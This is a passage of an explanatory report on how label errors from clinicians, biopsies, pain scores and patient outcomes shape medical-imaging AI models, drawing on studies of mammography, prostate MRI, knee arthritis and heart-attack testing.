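Measuring agreement alone is not enough to detect the problem. Suppose that in the example with 200 films, reader C had copied reader B. B and C would then agree on every film, and A, who is right 95 percent of the time, would agree with them on only 68 percent. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that B and C make no mistakes and that A is wrong on nearly a third of the films.

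## Why a model reproduces the mistakes clinicians share

Averaging corrects random mistakes because the correct labels on similar films outnumber them. If readers miss a tumour because of how it looks, they will miss it on similar films too, and few of those labels will be correct. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) calls medical image diagnosis "a canonical example" of label error that depends on the individual case.

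### A separate error rate for each kind of film

As before, let *q* be the true probability that a film with a certain appearance shows the disease. Let *m* be the miss rate, the chance that a reader calls such a film negative when the disease is present, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a reader calls it positive when the disease is absent. Then

observed probability = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

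*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this formula with *m* and *f* allowed to vary from case to case. The formula for random errors is the special case in which *m* and *f* both equal *r* on every film.

Readers who miss most cancers can still train a model that misses very few. Suppose they miss 60 percent of all cancers, whatever the cancers look like, and wrongly flag 4 percent of healthy films. A model trained on their labels learns to score a film that certainly shows cancer at 0.40 and a certainly healthy film at 0.04. If a film has probability *q* of showing cancer, its score is 0.04 + 0.36*q*. This rises with *q*, so the cancers still rank above the healthy films. A cut-off of 0.5 would miss every cancer, but a cut-off of 0.22 picks out exactly the films on which cancer is more likely than not.

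Now suppose readers' error rates depend on a lesion's appearance. They miss 95 percent of a subtle type of cancer and wrongly flag 10 percent of a certain benign lesion. A model trained on their labels scores the cancer 0.05 and the benign lesion 0.10. Because the benign lesion ranks higher, any cut-off low enough to catch the cancer also flags every one of the benign lesions.

The overall AUC may barely reflect the problem. Suppose a test set has 100 cancers, 20 of them subtle, and 1,000 healthy films, 100 of which show the benign lesion. The model scores the other cancers 0.90 and the other healthy films 0.01. The subtle cancers and benign lesions score in between, with every subtle cancer below 0.5 and below every benign lesion. The model then wrongly ranks only 2,000 of the 100,000 pairs of a cancer and a healthy film, so its AUC is 0.98. At a cut-off of 0.5, it still misses all 20 subtle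 cancers, a fifth of the total.

### When case-dependent errors are harmless

Error rates can vary from film to film without making the model reproduce readers' mistakes. Menon and colleagues prove that if the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal on each film and always below one half, the best yes-or-no answer for every film is the same as it would be with correct labels. This result does not cover the subtle cancer, because readers miss it far more often than they detect it.

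The ranking needs stronger conditions. Menon and colleagues mainly analyse the case where errors are most common on films that are about equally likely to show disease or health, and become rarer as the truth becomes more certain. They simulated this with handwritten sixes and sevens, after discarding the digits closest to the line dividing the two classes. Although 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, mostly on the more ambiguous digits, two simple models classified 94 and 96 percent of new digits correctly.

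How much a model could improve on readers depends on why they find a film difficult. When the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the question, *q* is near one half, and no model could do much better from the image alone. When the image contains a sign of disease that readers don't notice, *q* is near 1 but their error rate is still high. A model could improve on readers most with these films, but if it is trained on their labels, it learns the wrong answer.

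### Why more films and more readers do not help

With 100 films of the subtle cancer, a developer would expect about 5 positive labels, but chance could easily produce 2 or 9, so a model might score the cancer above the benign lesion by luck. With 10,000 films, the share of positive labels will almost certainly be between 4 and 6 percent, so the model will more reliably score the cancer below the benign lesion. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the general point that as the data grow, a model's predictions of the labels converge on the labels' real probabilities, but its estimates of the truth may remain wrong.

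Extra readers do no better, even if each one reads the film independently:

| How the readings become a label | Subtle cancers labelled positive | Benign lesions labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 5% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Positive if any of five flags it | 23% | 41% |

A majority vote among the three readers discards most of the few correct labels for subtle cancers. Counting a single reader's flag as positive labels more of the subtle cancers positive, but it also does so for the benign lesion, which still gets that label more often. Adjudication rarely helps because it requires disagreement, and all three readers would pass 86 percent of the subtle cancers as normal.

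Shared errors don't show up in agreement figures either. Two readers would agree on 90.5 percent of the subtle cancers even though each was wrong on 95 percent of them. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 studies and reports estimates of variability within and between observers ranging from 5 to 40 percent, but these estimates exclude the errors that readers share.

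### What the labels cannot reveal

With one label per film, a developer can't tell from the data how often the readers are wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the films with a certain appearance are labeled positive. This could happen if 5 percent of these patients have cancer and the readers are always right, if all of them have cancer and the readers miss 95 percent, or if none of them have cancer and the readers raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

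Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, prove that one label per case is never enough to recover the true answers without further assumptions. A yes-or-no question needs at least three labels per case. Disagreement among the three labels would rule out readers who are always right. It would not show whether these patients all have cancer or are all healthy, since each reader would flag 5 percent of the films either way.

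This is consistent with the theorem, under which enough labels can separate the groups of cases but can't establish which group is diseased. The obvious way for a developer to decide is to assume that readers are right more often than wrong, but that assumption is false for the subtle cancer.

### Random and consistent errors in tumour outlines

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared random and consistent errors by introducing them into good labels. The labels were outlines of brain tumours on MRI, in a collection of 7,729 image slices with a tumour and 8,475 without. They trained four networks to draw the outlines and tested them against unaltered labels using the Dice score. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

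The researchers created the random errors by warping each outline, moving points on a grid by random distances that averaged zero. Typical movements of 2 pixels had no measurable effect. Movements of 20 pixels, which they considered unrealistically large, lowered the Dice score by only 4 to 6 percent. They created the consistent errors by shifting every outline by the same amount. A shift of 5 pixels lowered the score by about 10 percent, and a shift of 30 pixels lowered it by about 53 percent for three of the networks.

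A warp and a shift differ in more than consistency, so the cropping experiment is a fairer comparison. Every version of it removed half of the tumour's area on average:

| Part of the outline removed | Effect on the Dice score |
|---|---|
| Always the left side | 5 to 8 percent lower |
| A randomly placed rectangle, always at least half the tumour's width and height | Lower, but by less |
| A randomly placed rectangle of any size | No reduction |

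More predictable errors generally did more harm, but omitting the left side of every tumour from the labels did surprisingly little harm. This may be because the left side of a tumour looks much like the right, so the networks could not easily tell which side was missing.

The fourth network, GenSeg, lost only 27 percent at the 30-pixel shift. It is also trained to turn slices with tumours into healthy-looking ones and back, so it learns something about tumours that doesn't come from the outlines.

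The experiment probably understates the harm of random errors. Vorontsov and Kadoury drew a new random error each time they trained a network on an outline, so over many passes the versions averaged out to roughly the right shape. A clinician's slip, however, stays the same throughout training. When the researchers paired some images with the wrong outlines and kept those pairings fixed, the networks did worse than if those images had been left out. The study is therefore good evidence that consistent errors do harm, but weaker evidence that random ones do little.

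### Recent tests on medical images

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) kept each wrong label fixed. One of their tests used about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. In the random version, a corrupted label could become any class, while in the image-dependent version a separate network chose the wrong label, favouring the classes the image most resembled.

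When the training labels had a nominal error rate of 20 percent, an ordinary network classified 91 percent of test images correctly with random errors and 93 percent with image-dependent ones. At 50 percent, it classified 93 percent correctly with random errors but only 76 percent with image-dependent ones. Image-dependent errors concentrate on one or two similar-looking classes, so a wrong label can outnumber the right one. Both results depended on stopping training at a good moment. By the end of training, the network had memorised many wrong labels, and accuracy had fallen to 52 percent with random errors and 57 percent with image-dependent ones.

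In this test, the image determined which wrong label it received but not how likely it was to be mislabelled. The result therefore applies when readers confuse lookalikes, not when they overlook subtle disease.

Special training methods recovered much of the lost accuracy. One of them, Co-teaching, uses two networks, and each trains on the examples that received the lowest penalties from the other. It reached 90 percent accuracy when half the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. But on a collection of skin lesions with some rare classes, it discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes early in training and never identified either class.

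A method that discards surprising labels would also discard the correct labels from the few readers who spotted the subtle cancer. If a model scores that cancer at 0.05, the penalty is 3.0 when the label is correctly positive and only 0.05 when it is wrongly negative.

The classifier described in *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (October 2026) has a similar limit. It beat its competitors on all six medical image collections once random label errors reached 30 percent, but its developers do not claim it is superior when errors depend on the image. The part of the model that resists noise can represent only smooth patterns, so it has trouble fitting isolated mistakes. It can still learn mistakes that cluster on ambiguous images, because they form a partly smooth pattern.

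Simulated errors are an imperfect substitute for clinicians' errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that in many existing tests, it is unclear what about an image caused the wrong label. It proposes creating the errors by blurring images or hiding parts of them, so that the cause is known. Ma and colleagues also used three datasets with real label errors, including eye photographs graded first by community health workers and then by experts. The methods that did best on simulated image-dependent errors did not do best on real errors.

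### Errors that fall on some patient groups more than others

Readers may also share errors that depend on who the patient is. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the result of such errors in models trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset, and all three combined (707,626 images). They measured underdiagnosis as the share of X-rays labelled with a disease that the model classified as "no finding", using the same cut-off for all patients.

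On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, a US public insurance that often covers people on low incomes. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert. But on the NIH collection, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, though few test films came from the oldest patients.

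Groups in which the models missed more disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noisier predictions would have raised both error rates, so the models must be selectively classifying patients in these groups as healthy. They suspect that the labels already contain doctors' underdiagnosis and that the models amplify it.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, reply that correct labels could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 are labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14 to 21 percent of women under 40. A model that can detect from the X-ray that a patient is young can improve its predictions by giving that patient a higher score for "no finding". With the same cut-off for every patient, it will then miss more of the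 young patients who are sick and raise fewer false alarms about those who are healthy.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a later study with some of the same researchers, gives this explanation some support. It also found more underdiagnosis among Black patients than White patients at a fixed cut-off. But it found no significant difference in AUC between the two groups, which suggests that the model ranked the films about equally well in both and that the cut-off caused much of the gap.

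Bernhardt and colleagues also object that the comparison still relies on the labels being right. Suppose radiologists overlook disease in a quarter of the sick patients in one group. A model that copies them will match the test labels and look fair, while one that finds all the disease will seem to overdiagnose that group.

The labelling software's mistakes do not fit the pattern of underdiagnosis well. A radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", and the label was right for only 64.1 percent. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. It did differ by age, but the labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, whereas underdiagnosis was highest among the young. The radiologist saw only the reports, so the check can't show whether the doctors who wrote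 them had overlooked more disease in some groups.

Gaps between patient groups may also have other causes. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) raises the general problem of confounding. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) examines whether breast tissue makes women's films harder to interpret by leaving the lungs underexposed. Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis in one such model differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, though the cause can't be inferred from the size of the gap.

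Researchers can isolate the effect of label errors by adding the errors themselves. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) relabelled a random 25 percent of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. It tested all of them on the original labels and repeated the experiment for several image collections and ways of grouping patients.

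The altered labels did no statistically significant harm when the model's AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9. In those cases, the model applied what it learned from the correctly labelled group to both. Where it could tell the groups apart more easily, accuracy fell further for the underdiagnosed group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) presents the same experiment as evidence that a model's ability to recognise a group determines how much effect that group's label errors have.

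The experiment shows that a model can learn underdiagnosis from its labels, but not whether the radiologists behind the public collections underdiagnosed anyone, or how much of the measured gaps such underdiagnosis would explain. The public labels cannot answer either question, because they record what the radiologists reported, not what the patients had. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend relabelling the images, which would help if the new readers did not make the same errors as the old ones. If the new readers miss the same disease, only evidence from outside the image can correct the labels.

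## What changes when labels come from biopsies, outcomes or patients

A developer can replace the clinician's opinion with evidence that the clinician never had. Pathologists can examine tissue from a biopsy or an operation, patients can report how much pain they feel, and hospital records show who went on to have a heart attack. The model still receives only the image or the record, but it learns to predict these findings instead of the clinician's opinion.

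In the earlier example, a model trained on readers' labels ranks the subtle cancer below a benign lesion. Trained on the same films with labels from accurate pathology, the same network learns to score the cancer near 1 and the benign lesion near 0, but only if the two look different on the film.

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent advocate of such labels. Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*, reports that Obermeyer told imaging specialists in a speech that expert labels introduce human bias and are limited by gaps in medical knowledge. "Machine learning should do better than humans, not just copy them," Obermeyer said. But outcome data are hard to get, and obtaining them took several years for an electrocardiogram study that Obermeyer co-leads. Obermeyer also co-wrote the studies of knee pain and heart attacks described below, so much of the evidence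 for these labels comes from one of their main supporters.

### Labels from removed prostates

Surgeons often treat prostate cancer by removing the whole gland. A pathologist can then look for cancer everywhere in it, including places where the radiologist saw nothing. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared labels for 115 such patients at Stanford. Each man had an MRI scan, typically about three months before surgery. Afterwards, the laboratory sliced the prostate in a 3D-printed mould made from the man's scan, so that the slices lined up with the MRI images. A program then mapped the pathology onto the scan.

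The researchers prepared four sets of labels for the same scans:

- Radiologists' outlines, drawn in routine care before the biopsy. The researchers kept an outline as cancer only if the pathology slides showed cancer inside it.
- A pathologist's outlines, drawn on the slides.
- Outlines of whole tumours by pathology software, which had learned from 1,133 biopsies at another institution.
- The same software's labels for each pixel, which separate the aggressive and slow-growing parts of a tumour.

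Checking the radiologists' outlines against the slides removed their false alarms, so any remaining disadvantage must come mainly from cancers they missed or from outlines that covered too little. Some of the missing area was not a mistake, because clinicians rarely need to outline a tumour on every slice of a scan.

In the 40 test patients, the radiologists outlined 30 tumours above the study's minimum size and the pathologist outlined 44. The tumours the radiologists outlined were also smaller, with an average volume 68 percent of the pathologist's, so the total volume in their labels was only about 47 percent of the total in the pathologist's. In the 75 training patients, it was about 70 percent. The models trained on the radiologists' labels therefore learned from better outlines than the test figures suggest.

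Bhattacharya and colleagues trained four network designs on each set of labels, making 16 models, and tested them on the 40 surgical patients and on 275 men who had had biopsies. Each cell in the table gives two AUCs for finding cancer. The first is for the surgical patients, measured against the pathologist's outlines. The second is for the 160 biopsy patients with confirmed cancer, measured against radiologists' biopsy-confirmed outlines.

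| Training labels | SPCNet | U-Net | Branched U-Net | DeepLabv3+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| Pathologist | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Software, whole tumours | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.79 |
| Software, each pixel | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.80 |

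The models trained on radiologists' outlines had the lowest average on the surgical patients but the highest on the biopsy patients, where no other training labels did better with any of the four networks. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this reversal to the test labels. Models score higher when they are tested on the same kind of label they were trained on, because they have learned its omissions and outlining style.

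The surgical test also gives the pathology-trained models this advantage, but it is still the better of the two tests because its labels include cancers that the radiologists missed. The differences are modest, though, and with 40 patients a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUC could be chance, because the AUC varied by about 0.2 from one patient to the next.

In the biopsy test, training SPCNet on the pathologist's outlines instead of the radiologists' left sensitivity at 70 percent but lowered specificity from 85 to 73 percent. Some of the extra alarms may have been real cancers that the test counted as errors because its labels cover only areas that a radiologist had outlined.

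Pathology labels could not make every tumour visible on MRI. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 percent of prostate tumours are barely visible or invisible on these scans. The models' outlines overlapped most with the radiologists' outlines, whichever labels the models had learned from. The team suggests that the cancers radiologists find are more prominent on MRI, which makes them easier for a network to learn too.

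SPCNet did learn to distinguish slow-growing from aggressive cancer better with pixel labels. Among the biopsy patients, it detected 33 percent of the slow-growing tumours when trained on pixel labels, and no more than 2 percent when trained on any other labels. In the other label sets, a whole tumour counted as aggressive if at least 1 percent of it was, so those sets contained very few examples of slow-growing cancer.

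### Larger prostate studies

Few hospitals have slides of whole prostates matched to MRI scans, so larger projects often combine biopsy results with radiologists' outlines. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a study across several centres, expert radiologists used the pathology reports to mark likely cancers, including visible tumours that the original report had left out. Biopsies sampled areas across the prostate as well as suspicious ones, so they could reveal some cancers that the first radiologist had missed.

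If a man had no biopsy and his original MRI report raised no suspicion of significant cancer, the researchers assumed he had none. For 90.4 percent of these men, a blood measure below the level that indicates elevated risk supported this assumption. For the others, the label depended more on the original radiologist's judgement.

*Evaluating deep learning and radiologist performance in volumetric prostate cancer analysis* (Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues, 2024) used pathology slides mapped onto the scan to evaluate both a deep-learning model and radiologists. With this kind of reference standard, a model can get credit for finding a cancer that the radiologist missed.

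### Labels from patients' pain

A biopsy can show whether a reader answered a diagnostic question correctly, while patients' reports can show that the question itself leaves something out. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, using signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space. Reliability between readers ranges from 0.56 to 0.80, according to *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning*. Averaging several readers' grades would make them more consistent, but it could not add a sign that isn't part of the scale. *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee* acknowledges that its network can "only be as good as the grading system it learns from".

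Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the scale does not measure. In 2021, a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tried to distinguish between these explanations by training a network on the patients' own pain scores. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* covered the work, and Gichoya and Celi (2021) discussed it for radiologists in *Beyond the AJR*.

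The team used 25,049 observations for development and 11,320 from other patients for testing, each pairing an X-ray with the pain score for one knee. The pain scores came from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. The team trained the network mainly to predict the pain score from the X-ray, but also to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, which encouraged it to learn medically meaningful signs. The radiologists' labels therefore still guided the training, though they were no longer its main target.

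In the test patients, the average pain score was 10.6 points worse for Black patients than for the others, on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the Kellgren-Lawrence grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it to 6.1 points. The grade therefore accounted for 9 percent of the gap and the prediction for 43 percent.

The network's prediction was just as strongly related to pain after the team adjusted for all 19 of the radiologists' features, so the network had not simply found a better way to combine the known signs. When the team removed every Black patient from the training data, the network's prediction accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. Pain labels therefore helped even without Black patients in the training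 data, and including them roughly doubled the benefit.

This could affect who is offered surgery. The team simulated a rule under which knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis would be considered for replacement. Measuring severity with the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 percent, although the number of knees classed as having severe arthritis stayed the same. HealthExec's *Want less bias in medical AI* reports that Obermeyer and the cardiologist Eric Topol think such training could widen access to knee replacement, if the result can be replicated.

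### What a pain score leaves unsettled

In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) object that Pierson's team attributed the gap to causes within the knee without giving a causal explanation. They also note that the study treats the pain questionnaire as the ground truth and that the network's opacity makes it hard to tell which features it uses. Health Imaging likewise reported that it was unclear what the algorithms had detected.

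A network can predict something about a patient from a knee X-ray without finding a sign of disease. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately trained networks to make absurd predictions from knee X-rays. One predicted with moderate accuracy which patients avoided refried beans, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says such models can use differences between clinics or X-ray machines, and that one learned to predict the year of the X-ray. A model that predicts pain could in principle also use differences between clinics if patients at one clinic reported more pain.

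Pierson's team tested for some of these possibilities. When they trained the network on data from four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, its prediction accounted for 31 percent of the racial gap on average, compared with 7 percent for the grade. The prediction's link with pain weakened but did not disappear when the team adjusted for site, age, body mass index and several other factors. Differences between clinics therefore do not explain most of the result, although the network might still use something the team did not measure.

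The network explains only 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grade. Even the network's score leaves more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained. Two arthritis researchers who were not involved in the study point to psychological and social factors, such as stress caused by racism, according to a summary of their comments by UNC School of Medicine. According to a review cited in the editorial *Special issue imaging and pain*, pain measures that neglect such factors are one reason why AI tools linking joint damage to pain have not reached routine use.

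Surgeons also need to know whether a new knee would relieve the pain, but the study didn't follow patients to find out. A high score shows that a knee looks like other painful knees, but doesn't establish that the joint is causing the pain.

### Labels from what happened next

Later events can show whether a doctor's decision was right, but only after researchers rule out good reasons for it that are missing from the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) designed their study of heart-attack testing, *Diagnosing Physician Error*, around this problem, using data from 246,265 emergency visits to one large US hospital.

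The definitive test for a blocked heart artery is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. The cardiologist can open a blockage with a metal tube called a stent. Some patients have a stress test first. Doctors ordered one of these two tests in 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of the tested patients then received a stent or bypass surgery.

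Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to a stent or bypass surgery, whereas a model trained on the doctors' decisions would learn whom they test. Their model used 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of the visit. They used its predictions to find groups of patients the doctors might have misjudged, then checked what had happened to those patients.

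Checking for unnecessary tests was fairly simple because the results were known. Among tested patients whose data was not used to train the model, 1 percent of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk received treatment, compared with 55 percent of the tenth with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

Missed patients were harder to identify. Doctors tested only 38.3 percent of the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the rest. Unlike the model, they could see how ill a patient looked and read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would have produced 2,738 more positive results, compared with 266 from the tests doctors did order in the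 same sample.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered 2,738 implausible and did not count those patients as mistakes. They looked for deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after the visit. If the doctors had correctly judged these patients to be at low risk, few should have had either. But the rate was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk group of untested patients and 6.8 percent in the next, both above the 2 percent at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test.

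The doctors might have recognised the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. The researchers had already excluded patients with known reasons against treatment. They also looked at untested patients who had not had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of having a heart problem. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3 percent of these patients had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 7.5 percent of all untested patients at that level of risk. The lower rate shows that the doctors did have some useful private knowledge, but it is still twice the guideline threshold, which suggests that they also overlooked patients.

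The researchers also compared emergency shifts with different testing rates. Because a patient's arrival time is partly chance, this comparison is roughly like an experiment. Among all patients, arriving on a shift with more testing had no clear effect on health. Among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, one-year mortality was about 2.6 percentage points lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least, a reduction of about a third.

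That effect seems large for testing alone. In one example from the study, the testing rate for high-risk patients differed by only about 3 percentage points between the top and bottom tenths of shifts, though by another estimate in the study, shifts vary much more. Doctors who test more might also give better care in other ways, although Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that lower-risk patients should then have benefited too. The evidence that doctors miss some patients also includes the results for patients without an ECG, which do not depend on this comparison.

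The study also suggests that a model trained to imitate doctors' testing decisions would miss information that helps predict blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of simpler risk models with different numbers of variables. The one that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage but had no detectable relation to whom the doctors tested.

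### Patients whom nobody tested

Labels based on tests exist only for patients whom a clinician chose to test. Researchers call these selective labels. They can bias a model even if every test result is correct.

Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have identical records, but their ECGs, which the doctor sees and the model does not, differ. Half of the patients with an abnormal ECG have a blockage, as do 5 percent of those with a normal one. The doctors test most of the first group and few of the second:

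| ECG | Patients | Tested | Blockages among the tested | Blockages among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 200 | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| Normal | 800 | 20 | 1 | 39 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 91 | 49 |

The true rate of blockage is 14 percent. A model trained only on tested patients learns a rate of 45.5 percent, because 91 of the 200 have a blockage. It would predict 364 blockages among the 800 untested patients, who have only 49. If the developer instead labels every untested patient healthy, including the 49 whose blockages the doctors missed, the model learns a rate of 9.1 percent. Training on more patients would not correct either figure.

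Giving the model the ECG would solve the problem in this example, because the tested patients in each row have the same rate of blockage as the untested ones. But the estimate for normal ECGs would come from only 20 patients. If the doctors had tested no patients with normal ECGs, the model would have no labels from which to learn their risk. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 percent of the patients who had one.

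Prostate biopsies are similarly selective. *Estimated diagnostic performance of prostate MRI performed with clinical suspicion* covers 12,191 MRI examinations, of which 46.5 percent had a pathology result within a year. Among examinations that the radiologist had given one of the two lowest suspicion scores, 14 to 18 percent had a result, depending on the facility. Significant cancer appeared in 54 percent of the examinations with pathology, or 25 percent of all examinations. A developer will probably overestimate how common cancer is by dropping the patients without pathology, and will underestimate it by counting them all as healthy if any of them had cancer.

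Selective labels can therefore bring back the shared errors that pathology was supposed to remove. If radiologists overlook a subtle cancer and nobody takes a biopsy, the case either has no label or is labelled "healthy". Following patients for longer can recover some of these cases, as in the Stockholm breast-screening study. Removing the whole prostate reveals missed tumours, but only in men whose doctors had already found enough cancer to operate.

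### Outcomes that treatment has changed

An outcome label records what happened after treatment, which may differ greatly from what would have happened without it. Suppose doctors always treat one disease, which kills 30 percent of patients without treatment and 10 percent with it, and never treat a second disease, which kills 15 percent. A model trained on deaths will rank the second disease as more dangerous. Its predictions are accurate while care stays the same, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to treat first would choose the wrong patients.

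Mullainathan and Obermeyer reduced this problem by looking for later heart problems only among untested patients, who had not received a stent. Deaths came from a national register, but their records included heart problems only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true number of events may have been higher. Pain scores have a similar weakness, since a patient who takes strong painkillers may report little pain from a badly damaged knee.

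### Judgement in the new labels

Pathologists also make mistakes and disagree, particularly about how aggressive a prostate cancer is. A biopsy needle can miss the worst part of a tumour. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared biopsy results with the software's reading of the whole prostate for 89 areas that radiologists had outlined. The two agreed on 77.5 percent of the areas. The software gave a more serious result for 10 areas, where the researchers think the needle may have missed the cancer. It gave a less serious result for another 10, most of which contained only small amounts of cancer, or of aggressive cancer.

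A pathologist's errors may harm an MRI model less than a radiologist's, even if they are equally common. Pathologists judge cells under a microscope, so their mistakes may have little to do with how the tumour looks on MRI. If so, the wrong labels are scattered among scans that look different, and training can average them out. Errors in matching the slides to the scan are less random. In the Stanford study they were about 2 to 3 millimetres, which matters most for small tumours. Partly for this reason, the study excluded tumours smaller than 250 cubic millimetres, so the models had no labelled examples of them.

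A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In the heart-attack study, a positive label meant that the patient had received a stent or bypass surgery, which depends on a cardiologist's decision as well as on the artery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that unnecessary stents would make testing look more productive than it was, so such stents cannot explain their finding that many tests were wasteful. But unnecessary stents would mislead a model trained on the same label to choose patients for treatment, because the training data would count them as correct decisions.

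Grote and Keeling mention an algorithm that allocated health resources using costs as a measure of need and put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs reflect the care people receive, so a patient who gets too little care can look healthier than they are.

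## Whether AI and clinicians fail on the same cases

A model that has learned its labellers' mistakes should miss the same cancers they miss. More broadly, AI should be less accurate on the kinds of cases where clinicians are less accurate. Researchers find roughly this pattern for mammograms, which have some of the best evidence. But a model and a radiologist can also miss the same cancer because it hardly shows on the image, so shared failures do not prove that the model learned them from its labellers.

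### Counting shared errors

Measuring the overlap requires cases that both the clinicians and the model have read. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 such cases, all from women in Seoul who had survived cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The researchers ran commercial software on the latest mammogram before each diagnosis and compared the results with the radiologists' original reports. A detection by the software counted only if it also marked the right place.

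The numbers in parentheses show what independent errors would produce. Each is the row total times the column total, divided by 454.

| | Radiologists found the cancer | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the cancer | 205 (145) | 66 (126) | 271 |
| Software missed it | 38 (98) | 145 (85) | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The software missed 16 percent of the cancers that the radiologists found and 69 percent of those they missed. If their errors were independent, both figures would be 40 percent. There were 145 cancers that both missed, 1.7 times as many as expected with independent errors.

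The claim therefore holds only as a tendency. The software found 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed, nearly a third of their misses, but its median score for these was 33 out of 100, compared with 81 for the cancers that both found.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, found a stronger overlap in Norway with a different program. When they counted the 3 percent of examinations with the highest AI scores as positive, the program flagged 81.5 percent of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 19.0 percent of the 1,812 interval cancers. It missed 1,468 interval cancers, about 2.5 times the 599 expected if its misses were independent of the radiologists' misses. When they counted the top 10 percent as positive, the program flagged 92.8 percent of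 the screen-detected cancers but still only 38.2 percent of the interval cancers.

The Norwegian scores cover a whole examination, so the program may have flagged some of the interval cancers because of something elsewhere in the breast. If so, the true overlap is larger.

### Cancers that two readers had passed as normal

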